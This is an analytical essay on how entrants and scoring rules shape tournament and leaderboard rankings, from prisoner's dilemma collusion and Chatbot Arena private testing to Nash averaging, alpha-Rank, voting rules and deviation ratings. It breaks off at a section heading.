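The prize influences who enters and what they build. A travel scholarship like ANAC's is probably worth more to a student than to a company with a commercial negotiating agent. If only first place wins a prize, entrants have reason to build agents that take risks a user would not want.

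Suppose an entrant expects its best rival to score 70 and has two versions of its own agent. The cautious version always scores 65. The risky version exploits one kind of opponent, and scores 75 if enough of that kind enter and 40 otherwise. The entrant thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that enough will enter, so the risky version's expected score is 0.3 × 75 + 0.7 × 40 = 50.5. The cautious version scores 14.5 points more on average but never beats a rival that scores 70, so an entrant who wants to win should submit the risky one.

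Playing more matches doesn't remove this risk, which depends on who enters. If ten entrants each take such a gamble independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.7^{10}$, or 97 per cent. The organisers would then almost certainly announce a winner that scored 75 points but had an expected score of 50.5.

An agent can also finish first by damaging its rivals. Suppose it has 65 points and the leader has 70. A tactic that lowers the agent's score by 3 points and the leader's by 10 would let the agent win 62 to 60, but a user who cares only about the agent's own score would be 3 points worse off.

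One prompt in the logistics tournament asked for an agent that "maximizes profit and wins the competition", but the tournament ranked agents by matches won. An agent that earns slightly more than its opponent in every match ranks above one that earns far more in 60 per cent of matches and slightly less in the rest, though a delivery company might well prefer the second agent.

Organisers can reduce the problem by paying for points instead of places, as the Santa Fe trading tournament did. In the example above, an entrant paid this way would earn more on average with the cautious version. Entrants may still care more about being able to say they won.

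### The Southampton team in 2004

Organisers marked the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's work with new prisoner's dilemma tournaments in 2004 and 2005. Researchers could submit more than one program, and a University of Southampton team used this to enter programs that worked together. *Error-Correcting Codes for Team Coordination within a Noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Tournament* explains the method (Rogers, Dash and colleagues).

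1. Every team program opens with a fixed sequence of moves, whatever its opponent does. The sequence works as a password.
2. If an ordinary member recognises the team's leader, it cooperates for the rest of the match while the leader defects.
3. If it recognises another ordinary member, both cooperate.
4. If it doesn't recognise its opponent, it always defects.

The leader can play tit for tat or something better against outsiders. Members lose more points in each match with a longer password, but an outsider is less likely to produce it by accident. For tournaments with noise, the team used error-correcting codes so that members could recognise a password even if some of its moves were changed.

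In a 200-move match, ignoring the opening moves, each ordinary member gives the leader 1,000 points and each rival at most about 200. Each added member therefore puts the leader about 800 points further ahead of its rivals. Rogers and colleagues found that a team could give its leader a clear advantage while making up less than 15 per cent of the field.

The 2004 tournament without noise had 223 programs. *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Slany and Kienreich, attributes 112 of them to Southampton and reprints the leading scores. Slany and Kienreich belonged to a rival team from Graz, Austria.

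| Place | Program | Entered by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | StarSN | Southampton | 117,057 |
| 2 | StarS | Southampton | 110,611 |
| 3 | StarSL | Southampton | 110,511 |
| 4 | Grim | Organisers | 100,611 |
| 5 | OmegaTitForTat | Graz | 100,604 |
| 6 | ADEPT | Graz | 96,291 |

Slany and Kienreich were not sure that all 112 programs belonged to one group, and the scores suggest that not all of them helped the winner, StarSN. If the other 111 had each given StarSN 1,000 points, only about 6,000 of its points would have come from its other 112 matches, an average of 54 per match. A program that always defects gets at least 200 in a match of that length.

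The team also affected the order of the programs outside it. Grim cooperates until its opponent defects and then defects for the rest of the match, so it lost little to the hostile team members. OmegaTitForTat kept trying to restore cooperation with them and lost points each time. Slany and Kienreich think this explains why Grim did so well. (Grim also played 0.92 per cent more games than OmegaTitForTat, which was more than enough to account for its seven-point lead.)

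Both teams could argue that cooperation between entries was legitimate. Rogers and colleagues point to the invitation to enter several players, and Slany and Kienreich say the call for entries explicitly allowed cooperative strategies. The Graz team had entered groups of its own, although it conceded that such signalling did not fit the original idea of the game. It complained of unequal treatment because it had submitted more than 10,000 copies of a helper program, after what it took as encouragement from an organiser, and the organisers accepted only one. It calculates that 100 extra helpers would have given ADEPT 196,291 points to StarSN's 137,057.

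This calculation is simple and probably right. It shows that under these rules, a team with enough helpers could make almost any sensible leader win, but it doesn't show that ADEPT was a better strategy. A user who adopted StarSN because it came first would have been disappointed, since they would not have had its helpers.

In 2005 the organisers added a league that allowed one program per team. APavlov won it, 1.2 per cent ahead of OmegaTitForTat. The main league still allowed groups of programs, and the Graz team won it with a leader and 20 helpers.

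In a smaller example, one of Yamamoto's students entered two programs, KNG and SPY, and SPY recognised KNG and let it win. KNG averaged 968 points against SPY but only 457 overall, which put it seventh. Yamamoto concludes that collusion was ineffective, which is true with one helper. But if the student had entered three copies of SPY, KNG would have won with 525 points to DWC's 493, according to the published match scores. The finding that nice programs come first therefore holds if any single program is withdrawn, but not if two more copies of SPY, which came tenth, are added.

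### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

An entrant can also benefit from several entries that never help one another, if it can test them all and publish only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that large companies did this on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard of language models now called Arena. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into scores, adjusting for the opponents each language model faced.

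Singh and colleagues analysed about 2 million votes from January 2024 to April 2025 on 243 models from 42 providers. They also collected 5,800 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 to find models being tested under code names. They attributed 27 of these models to Meta, all tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard.

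Suppose a provider tests $N$ equally good variants with true score $\beta$, and that chance gives each measured score $\hat\beta_k$ a standard deviation of $\sigma$. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the expected best score is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{k\le N}\hat\beta_k\Big]=\beta+c_N\,\sigma,$$

where $c_N$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. For a model that wins half of its $n$ votes, $\sigma$ is about $347/\sqrt n$ points, ignoring ties. The table shows how much the provider gains on average from chance alone.

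| Variants tested | $c_N$ | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues report much larger gains from a simulation. They give about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, which is odd because the gain should rise with the number of variants. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the effect came from an arbitrary choice of variance. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which is close to the table's figure.

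The researchers also submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena replied that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. That is correct, but the criticism still holds because a provider that reports only its best score benefits from noise, and a gain of 10 or 20 points can be enough to pass several models.

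When the variants really differ, some of the gain is genuine. Two versions of a larger Cohere model, for example, scored 1097 and 1059. LMArena argues that helping a provider find its best model is good, which is reasonable if the provider releases the version it tested. But in April 2025, LMArena said that Meta's high-scoring entry was a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised for human preference, and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the public version as a separate entry.

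Private entries also give developers more data. When Singh and colleagues increased their variants from one to three, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 per cent. They estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the leaderboard's data. In their experiment, training a model partly on such data raised its win rate from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar prompts. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 prompts and a language model as judge, so the result may not carry over to human votes.

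The two sides also disagree about whether the opportunity was open to everyone. LMArena says any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024. But it also promised that a future version of the policy would "explicitly state" that all providers could test several variants. This suggests the policy had been unclear on this, and a small laboratory might not have known to ask.

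Willison also objects that unpublished scores hide how well companies are doing at building useful models. A company that needed 27 attempts to reach a score may differ from one that needed two, even if their released models are equally good.

### What Arena changed

In its 2025 reply, LMArena promised that if a provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 new votes. The rule it adopted on 18 September 2025 is broader but vaguer. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, any model that was tested anonymously gets a "preliminary" tag until it has "enough fresh votes" after its release.

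Arena's policy *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, also deals with the problem that Llama 4 raised. A provider that wants a score listed before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it intends to release. Arena removes the model if the two differ. Once testing of a public model has begun, the provider cannot stop it or withhold the score.

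The version of Arena's policy in force in late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, tightens the definition of a publicly available model but leaves the rules on private testing largely unchanged. Providers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a variant before its test is complete. The policy sets no fixed limit on the number of variants and doesn't require anyone to publish scores for unreleased ones. Private testing is common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

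New votes reduce the bias from choosing the best score, but they don't remove it if Arena pools them with the old ones. With 2,000 votes from before the release and 2,000 after it, about half of the original gain remains. A score based only on the new votes would not have this bias, and Arena can calculate one. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards.

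### Limits, identity checks and disclosure

Limiting each team to one entry is the simplest defence against both helpers and selective reporting. But it also reduces the variety that organisers wanted from an open competition, because an entrant with one cautious design and one strange one will probably submit the cautious one. Organisers can keep more variety by accepting several entries per team but counting only one towards the ranking, provided that the team's other entries don't play against it. They can also use a rating method designed to ignore clones, although this won't exclude helpers that behave differently from their leader.

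Singh and colleagues suggest limiting providers to, for example, three private variants at a time. This alone would achieve little, because a provider could test nine batches of three and report the best of 27. The limit has to cover every variant tested before a release, so organisers have to decide when a revised model counts as a new one. A low limit also discourages providers from using the site to find faults in early versions.

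A limit per team works only if the organisers know who belongs to which team. The Graz team entered two programs in 2004 under the name of an invented person, Constantin Ionescu, and had prepared more false identities. Checking identity documents would have stopped this, but it would have taken time and reduced entrants' privacy, and it might have put off hobbyists like those who made up most of the entrants in Axelrod's second tournament. It would not stop real people from colluding. Slany taught 750 computer science students a year and noted that, in theory, he could have persuaded all of them to enter.

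Organisers could look for collusion in the moves, but they risk accusing innocent entrants. Slany and Kienreich at first suspected that APavlov had helpers in the 2005 single-entry league, because some of the lowest-scoring programs let it exploit them. The same programs also let OmegaTitForTat exploit them, and the Graz team that entered it knew it had not arranged this. APavlov and OmegaTitForTat both try to restore cooperation after it breaks down, and the moves they use to do so happened to make the weak programs cooperate. Slany and Kienreich concluded that there had most likely been no collusion, and they argue that no general procedure can detect it in every case.

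Disclosure doesn't prevent multiple entries, but it lets readers allow for them. Singh and colleagues want the leaderboard to publish every score permanently, including those of private variants. The burden would fall mainly on providers, who would reveal unfinished products and failed experiments to competitors, and some might stop testing in public. A less burdensome rule would be to publish only the number of variants tested and the number of votes each received. Readers could then estimate the gain from chance with the formula above, though they still couldn't tell how good the withdrawn variants were.

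## Can a scoring rule remove the influence of who entered?

A scoring rule can remove part of the influence of who entered. Under some rules, adding exact copies of a strategy doesn't change any entry's score. But scores still depend on which different strategies people entered. These rules also produce many ties, small errors in the payoffs can change their results a lot, and in games like the prisoner's dilemma they may allow more than one solution.

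### Averages and Elo ratings

Suppose four programs enter a rock-paper-scissors tournament, and two of them always play scissors. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0.

| | Against rock | Against paper | Against scissors 1 | Against scissors 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Scissors 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Scissors 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

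All three totals would be 0 without the second scissors. Adding it makes rock win the tournament and puts paper last, although no strategy has changed and paper still beats rock every time.

Elo ratings give more credit for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. If players $i$ and $j$ have ratings $r_i$ and $r_j$, the predicted probability that $i$ wins is

$$\hat p_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}.$$

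A 100-point lead means a 64 per cent chance of winning. After each match, player $i$'s rating changes by $\eta(S-\hat p_{ij})$, where $S$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $\eta$ is usually 16 or 32. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that the ratings settle when each player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

If a draw counts as half a win, this puts rock 92 points above the two scissors programs and paper 92 points below them in the four-program tournament. The formula then gives rock a 74 per cent chance of beating paper, although rock always loses that match.

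The error comes from using one number per entry. The formula gives the odds of $i$ beating $j$ as $10^{(r_i-r_j)/400}$. If we multiply the odds of A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, the ratings cancel and the product is always 1. But if each usually beats the next, all three odds are above 1, and so is their product. No set of ratings can therefore fit such a cycle of results, which is called non-transitive.

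Cycles also occur between serious programs. Balduzzi and colleagues found one among two versions of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and an older program called Zen. One version used a value network, which judges positions, and the other used a policy network, which suggests moves.

| Match | Actual win rate of the first program | Elo's prediction | Prediction with two extra numbers per program |
|---|---|---|---|
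| Value network v. policy network | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy network v. Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen v. value network | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo's predicted favourite is wrong in two of the three matches. The last column comes from an extension of Elo that gives each program $i$ two more numbers, $c_{i1}$ and $c_{i2}$, and adds $c_{i1}c_{j2}-c_{i2}c_{j1}$ to the rating difference. This term can favour each program over the next in a cycle. The researchers seem to have fitted both models to the same win rates they were predicting, so the model with more numbers was bound to look better. The table still shows that Elo misses cycles.

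Copies of an agent can distort Elo ratings even when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55 per cent of the time, B beats C 52 per cent and A beats C 90 per cent. With one copy of each, Elo predicts that A will beat C about 78 per cent of the time. With ten copies of B, the prediction falls to about 63 per cent, because most matches are close contests against B. The order of the three stays the same, but the gap between A and C looks much smaller than it is.

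If win rates follow Elo's formula, adding copies of an entry changes the ratings only by chance, so Elo is a better measure than a plain average of win rates. Organisers can check whether the formula holds by taking each group of three entries, A, B and C, and multiplying the odds that A beats B, that B beats C and that C beats A. The product should be close to 1.

### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose a method called Nash averaging, which replaces the entries' actual shares of the field with weights calculated from the results.

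1. Write the results as a table in which A's result against B is the negative of B's result against A. The rock-paper-scissors table already has this form. For win rates, the researchers use the log odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are zero when two entries are evenly matched.
2. Treat the table as a game between two imaginary players. Each picks an entry, or picks at random with fixed probabilities. One player receives the number in the table and the other pays it, so the game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss.
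3. Find the Nash equilibrium of this game. If there are several, take the one with the highest entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\log p_i$, which spreads the probability most evenly. A table of this form has exactly one.
4. Score each entry by its average result against the equilibrium probabilities $p^*_j$.

If $A_{ij}$ is the result of entry $i$ against entry $j$, the score is

$$n_i=\sum_j p^*_j A_{ij}.$$

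This is the ordinary score formula with equilibrium weights in place of the field's shares.

In the example with two scissors, the equilibrium gives a third of the weight each to rock, paper and the two scissors combined. The scissors' third can be divided between them in any way, and the entropy rule splits it equally, so each gets 1/6. Rock now scores −1/3 against paper and 1/6 against each scissors, for a total of zero. Every other entry also scores zero, as it would without the copy. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that exact copies never affect the scores under this method.

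Nash averaging also stops entries from winning by beating weak opponents by large margins. If one entry beats all the others, it gets all the weight. Every entry's score is then its result against that one, so an entrant gains nothing by beating the bottom half of the field more heavily.

But every entry with positive weight gets the same score, so ties for first place are common. A tie may correctly describe a cycle, but organisers with one prize would need another way to choose the winner.

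Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019) used the method in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* to choose opponents for simulated two-a-side football. Ten trained teams played a million matches, and the method gave weight to only three of them, A, B and C. A won or drew 59.7 per cent of its matches against B, B won or drew 71.1 per cent against C, and C won or drew 65.3 per cent against A. These figures suggest a cycle, but they include draws, so they don't quite establish that each team beat the next more often than it lost. The researchers then used the three teams as fixed opponents for testing new ones.

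Balduzzi and colleagues also applied the method to 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari video games. One imaginary player picked agents and the other picked the games hardest for them. The human baseline tied with the best programs, and the researchers concluded that the programs had seemed better because the set of games suited them. That conclusion depends on giving most weight to the hardest games, which is reasonable for finding weaknesses but less so for measuring typical performance.

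### Ranking by survival

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) object in *α-Rank* that a Nash equilibrium can be very hard to compute, that a game may have several, and that players who keep adapting to one another may never reach one. Their method instead ranks entries by how long each survives in a mathematical model of copying.

In its simplest form, the model has one population of $m$ members, all using the same entry. One member switches to a different entry, and the members then copy one another, favouring whichever entry scores higher. If the new entry's score minus the old one's is $\Delta$, the new entry takes over the whole population with probability

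$$\rho=\frac{1-e^{-\alpha\Delta}}{1-e^{-m\alpha\Delta}},$$

or $1/m$ if the scores are equal. The number $\alpha$ determines how strongly scores affect copying. When it is large, a better entry almost always takes over and a worse one almost never does. New entries arrive so rarely that the population always settles on one before the next appears. The ranking is the share of time that the population spends on each entry in the long run, and the researchers increase $\alpha$ until the ranking stops changing.

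This process has a single long-run result, and it works for games with more than two players and for games that aren't zero-sum. When $\alpha$ is very large, multiplying all payoffs by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change the ranking. Omidshafiei and colleagues applied the method to versions of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, to simulated football, and to poker. These applications show that the calculation is practical, but they can't show that the ranking is correct, because nobody has an independent correct ranking to compare it with.

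α-Rank does not ignore copies. With one rock, one paper and one scissors, the population spends a third of its time on each. With a second scissors and a large $\alpha$, it spends 40 per cent of its time on rock and 20 per cent on each of the others. Two entries can now displace paper, so the population leaves paper twice as fast. Rock comes first, just as it does under the plain average.

### Ranking by votes

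Lanctot and colleagues borrow methods from voting theory. They treat each task or match as a voter that ranks the entries, then combine the rankings with a voting rule. Only the order counts, so organisers can combine tasks with different units without deciding how many points in one equal a second saved in another. The drawback is that a narrow win counts as much as a large one.

Voting rules differ in what they guarantee, and the researchers favour one called maximal lotteries. Let $M_{xy}$ be the number of voters who prefer entry $x$ to entry $y$, minus the number who prefer $y$ to $x$. The rule uses these margins as payoffs in a zero-sum game and finds an equilibrium, much as Nash averaging does with log odds. The winners are the entries with positive probability in that equilibrium. To produce a full ranking, the researchers remove the winners and repeat the calculation with the rest.

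Maximal lotteries and two of the other rules they tested, ranked pairs and Schulze, resist clones among the candidates. In voting theory, clones are candidates that every voter ranks next to one another, so they needn't be exact copies. The guarantee doesn't cover copies of voters, and in a round robin an entry can be both a candidate and a voter. Suppose each opponent ranks all the entries by their results against it. The second scissors then adds a vote as well as a candidate. Rock ties with paper and beats each scissors by three votes to one, so rock wins. If each match counts as one vote between two entries, the extra scissors has no such effect.

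Liu, Gemp and colleagues argue in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) that this one-sided protection is not enough for leaderboards where anyone can submit prompts, because a user could submit many similar prompts that favour one model. Lanctot and colleagues defend it because it lets an evaluator who thinks one task matters twice as much as another give that task two votes. Both are right about their own case, since a task should get extra weight if the organisers chose that weight for a reason, but not if it depends on who happened to take part.

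The voting methods did well when Lanctot and colleagues compared them with Nash averaging on eight Atari programs and 54 games. All nine voting rules ranked a program called Rainbow first, while Nash averaging gave a four-way tie and put weight on only four games. When the researchers added a random player and a human baseline, the voting rules kept the original eight in almost the same order. Nash averaging produced a different four-way tie, again based on four games, only one of which had received weight before. Adding copies of an existing entrant doesn't affect Nash averaging, but its results can still change a lot when a new entrant is added.

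They also tested predictions for Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances, using 31,049 games between people. They ranked the players from about nine tenths of the games and compared the ranking with the finishing orders in the rest. Two versions of approval voting and a rule called Copeland had significantly lower error than Elo, but according to the researchers' comparison, none of the three resists clones. They didn't test maximal lotteries on this data, for which the table of margins would have had about 2.8 billion cells. The experiment therefore supports using voting methods to forecast results, but it isn't evidence for the rule the researchers recommend.

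### Games with several equilibria

Nash averaging needs a zero-sum game, and the prisoner's dilemma isn't one. In the earlier example with ten-round matches, a field where everyone plays always-defect is an equilibrium, because a player who switches to either of the other strategies scores lower. A field where everyone plays tit for tat is also an equilibrium, so the entries' scores depend on which equilibrium the organisers use.

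| Equilibrium | Always-cooperate | Always-defect | Tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone always defects | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Everyone plays tit for tat | 30 | 14 | 30 |

Always-cooperate comes last in one row and ties for first in the other. Liu and colleagues compare the problem to deciding which side of the road to drive on, where either choice is an equilibrium and the theory doesn't determine which to use.

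Organisers could make the game zero-sum by scoring each match as the difference between the two players' points, but this rewards a player for reducing its opponent's score. The next table shows which strategy would come first under several scoring rules in the two fields used earlier. Each field's shares are listed in the order always-cooperate, always-defect, tit for tat.

| Rule | First place with shares 20/20/60 | First place with shares 60/20/20 |
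|---|---|---|
| Average score | Tit for tat | Always-defect |
| Nash averaging on point differences | Always-defect | Always-defect |
| α-Rank with one population | Always-defect | Always-defect |
| Voting, with each match as a vote | Always-defect | Always-defect |
| Voting, with each opponent as a voter | Tit for tat | Always-defect |

Three of these rules remove the effect of the shares, giving the same winner in both fields. They do so only because, like a count of matches won, they measure which of two entries outscores the other instead of how many points each earns. None of them counts the 30 points that each copy of tit for tat earns when it plays another copy.

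α-Rank also has a version with two populations, one for each side of the match, which does count those 30 points. If the field contains only always-defect and tit for tat, both populations spend nearly all their time on tit for tat when $\alpha$ is large. If somebody enters always-cooperate, they spend nearly all their time on always-defect. The reason is that a population can drift from tit for tat to always-cooperate at no cost, and the other population then does better by defecting. So one weak entry can reverse the order of the other two.

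To choose an equilibrium, Liu and colleagues start with players who choose almost at random, then gradually make them more responsive to payoffs and follow the equilibrium as it changes. In the prisoner's dilemma example, when players choose evenly among three programs, one of each kind, always-defect averages 24.7 points and tit for tat averages 23. If the field has three copies of tit for tat, an even choice among the five programs gives always-defect 20.4 and tit for tat 25.8. The copies therefore affect where the procedure starts and perhaps which equilibrium it reaches.

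To prevent this, the researchers replace ordinary entropy with a measure that accounts for how similar two strategies' payoffs are. Exact copies of a strategy then share the starting weight that a single copy would have. Each strategy's rating is how much a player would gain or lose on average by switching to it from the chosen equilibrium.

They tested the method on 17 language models and 500 prompts, using a game in which two players each choose a model and a third chooses a prompt. The third player gains by choosing prompts on which the two models' answers differ in quality. The researchers then added up to 500 duplicate prompts on which the top-ranked model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, did badly. Its Elo rank had fallen sharply after 250 duplicates, but its equilibrium rank stayed first. With ordinary entropy, the equilibrium rankings changed too, so using an equilibrium did not by itself stop duplicates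 from affecting the rankings.

This is good evidence that the method ignores duplicate prompts, as the researchers designed it to, but weaker evidence that the original ranking was right. Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged every answer, and the researchers warn that it may have favoured itself. They found 128 mixed equilibria in this game and chose the one they say is least risky for a player who is unsure what the others will do. That is a reason to choose it, but it doesn't prove that this equilibrium gives the best ranking.

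### A rating that avoids choosing

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to select one equilibrium. It uses a more permissive kind, the coarse correlated equilibrium. A mediator draws a combination of strategies from a known probability distribution and tells each player what to play. Before the draw, any player can refuse and commit to one fixed strategy instead. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player gains on average by refusing.

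The rating of a strategy $a'$ is the average gain from refusing and playing it:

$$r(a')=\sum_a\sigma(a)\big[G(a',a_{-})-G(a)\big].$$

Here $\sigma(a)$ is the probability of combination $a$, $G$ is the player's payoff and $a_{-}$ is what the others play. The calculation finds the distribution that makes the largest of these gains as small as possible. It fixes the ratings of the strategies that reach this maximum, then repeats for the rest. The ratings are unique, although several distributions may produce them.

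Marris and colleagues prove that adding an exact copy of a strategy, or a mix of existing strategies, doesn't change the ratings. They also prove that a strategy that always does at least as well as another never gets a lower rating. Their proofs cover any number of players and also apply to games that aren't zero-sum.

In the prisoner's dilemma example, always-defect and tit for tat tie at −3.32 and always-cooperate gets −6.04, whatever share of the entrants uses each strategy. But because of the tie, the method doesn't show whether always-defect or tit for tat is better, which is the question a reader is most likely to ask. The mediator's distribution is also an odd standard of comparison, because no player in an ordinary tournament faces opponents arranged this way. In 40 per cent of matches both players use tit for tat, and in the other 60 per cent one always cooperates while the other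 always defects.

Marris and colleagues also rated language models using August 2024 results on 18 tasks. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro tied for first, each doing especially well on a different task. The researchers consider the tie appropriate because choosing between the four requires a view about which tasks matter. This is reasonable for a general leaderboard, but a company that only wants code written could look at the coding results.

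Another experiment started with eight random strategies for each player in a game and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. Both plain averages and deviation ratings moved the group closer to an equilibrium of the full game when the game was zero-sum, but only deviation ratings did when it wasn't. This result is more informative than another proof about copies, because the full game contained strategies outside the small group. But distance from equilibrium naturally suits a rating based on equilibria, and the strategies' average payoffs changed in much the same way under both methods.

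### Near-clones and noisy payoffs

A small error in the results can greatly change a Nash average. Suppose A beats B and B beats C, each in 82 per cent of matches, while A and C are almost evenly matched. The table gives the log-odds scores for two possible win rates between A and C.

| | A beats C in 49.5% of matches | A beats C in 50.5% of matches |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium weight of A | 49.7% | 100% |
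| Equilibrium weight of B | 0.7% | 0% |
| Equilibrium weight of C | 49.7% | 0% |
| B's Nash average | 0 | −1.5 |
| B's plain average | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, the three entries form a cycle, so they all score zero. In the second, A beats both of the others, and B's score is its poor result against A. B loses 1.5 points because of matches between A and C. If A's true win rate against C is 49.5 per cent, A has about a one-in-six chance of winning more than half of 10,000 of their matches through luck.

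Balduzzi and colleagues point out that if the measured results are slightly wrong, an equilibrium mixture of entries that looks unbeatable can in fact be beaten only slightly. This helps someone who wants to use the mixture, but an entrant's rank depends on the weights, which can still jump. The paper also mentions a smoother approximation to the equilibrium, which would reduce the jumps but would no longer ignore copies.

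A near-clone can cause the same kind of jump. Starting from the second column, suppose somebody enters a program that plays almost exactly like C but beats A in 50.5 per cent of matches. The cycle returns and B's score rises from −1.5 to 0. An exact copy of C would have changed nothing. Entrants who submit variants of a published program are more likely to produce near-clones than exact copies.

Liu and colleagues' similarity measure treats near-clones as partly the same strategy, which should reduce their effect on the rankings. They report that the rankings worsen only gradually when the added prompts are near-duplicates, although their proof that the rankings stay the same covers only exact duplicates. Someone also has to decide how similar two strategies must be to count as nearly the same, and a different threshold could change the ranking.

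### What equilibrium weights leave out

Equilibrium weights don't predict which opponents an agent will meet in use. Marris and colleagues argue that if scissors is easy to beat, we should expect to meet it less often, so beating it should count for less. That makes sense if opponents care about their results and can change strategy. It makes less sense for an agent that bargains with a company's customers, many of whom may keep conceding too easily for years. Nash averaging may give these customers no weight, even if most of the company's profit comes from them. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method takes control away from users, who may have good reason to want different weights, such as ones that match the opponents they expect.

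The weights can only cover strategies that somebody entered. If a rock-paper-scissors tournament has one rock and 50 scissors, rock comes first under every rule described here. Nash averaging correctly counts the 50 scissors as one strategy, but it can't account for paper, which nobody entered. If someone then enters paper, all the Nash averages become zero. Similarly, no reweighting of the payoff table from Axelrod's second tournament could have revealed the rules that his genetic algorithm later found, because the table had no rows for them.

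## What changes when the organisers choose the opponents?

When the organisers choose the opponents, an entry's score no longer depends on who else entered. Scores are then easier to compare, and a team gains nothing by entering extra agents to help its main one. But the organisers' choice of opponents can affect the ranking as much as entrants' decisions do when entrants play one another. In a 2024 contest for language-model agents, the entry that led against the organisers' opponents came last of six, by Elo rating, when the finalists played one another.

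### Residents and visitors

The agent under test is called the focal agent. The organisers build and choose its counterparts, which are called the background population. In games with more than two players, the organisers also decide how many copies of the focal agent take part. These copies are the majority of players in resident mode and the minority in visitor mode.

Organisers use both modes because an agent can do well in one and badly in the other. A single agent that takes too much of a shared resource may do little harm, but a group made up mostly of its copies could exhaust the resource.

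The ten-round prisoner's dilemma shows how much the mode matters. Let $m$ be the share of players that are copies of focal agent $i$, and let the rest all use background strategy $b$. If everyone plays everyone, including their own copies, the focal agent's average score is

$$m\,u_{ii}+(1-m)\,u_{ib}.$$

The table uses $m=0.8$ for resident mode and $m=0.2$ for visitor mode.

| Focal agent | Resident, with unconditional cooperators | Resident, with unconditional defectors | Visitor, with unconditional cooperators | Visitor, with unconditional defectors |
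|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 30 | 24 | 30 | 6 |
| Always-defect | 18 | 10 | 42 | 10 |
| Tit for tat | 30 | 25.8 | 30 | 13.2 |

Tit for tat has the highest average in resident mode, with 27.9 points, and always-defect has the highest in visitor mode, with 26. If the organisers decide that unconditional cooperators are unrealistic and replace them with tit for tat in visitor mode, always-defect's visitor average drops to 11.6 and it falls from first place to last, even though the entrants have changed nothing.

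### Playing Hanabi with strangers

In the card game Hanabi, players work together to build five stacks of cards, for a maximum of 25 points. They can see everyone's cards except their own and can give one another only a limited number of hints. A Hanabi competition planned for a 2018 conference used separate tracks to test how well agents played with copies of themselves (the mirror track) and with agents their designers didn't know (the mixed track).

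*Evolving Agents for the Hanabi 2018 CIG Competition* (Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, 2018) compares earlier programs. The program that did best when playing with copies of itself averaged 24.68 points in five-player games. It used a code that let a player tell all the others what to do with a single hint. Canaan and colleagues consider such programs unsuitable for mixed play because a partner who doesn't know the code can't follow it. A near-maximum score with copies is therefore no evidence that an agent can work with unfamiliar partners.

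Canaan and colleagues prepared for the mixed track by guessing which agents theirs would play with. One of the competition's organisers had co-written an earlier study that used a pool of seven agents, so Canaan and colleagues trained their agent with those seven. They used a genetic algorithm to choose and order simple rules, such as when to play a card or give a hint. The evolved agent averaged 11.45 points with the pool. The best earlier agent, Piers, had scored 11.18 in the original study and 11.28 when Canaan and colleagues reproduced it, so the improvement was small. It was also measured with the agent's training partners, and the competition's actual pool might have been different.

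The pool included one agent that made random legal moves and another that was deliberately flawed. Together they accounted for two sevenths of every agent's mixed score. That is reasonable if the organisers want agents to cope with incompetent partners, but an agent that excels with good partners might rank higher in a pool without these two.

### The Melting Pot contest

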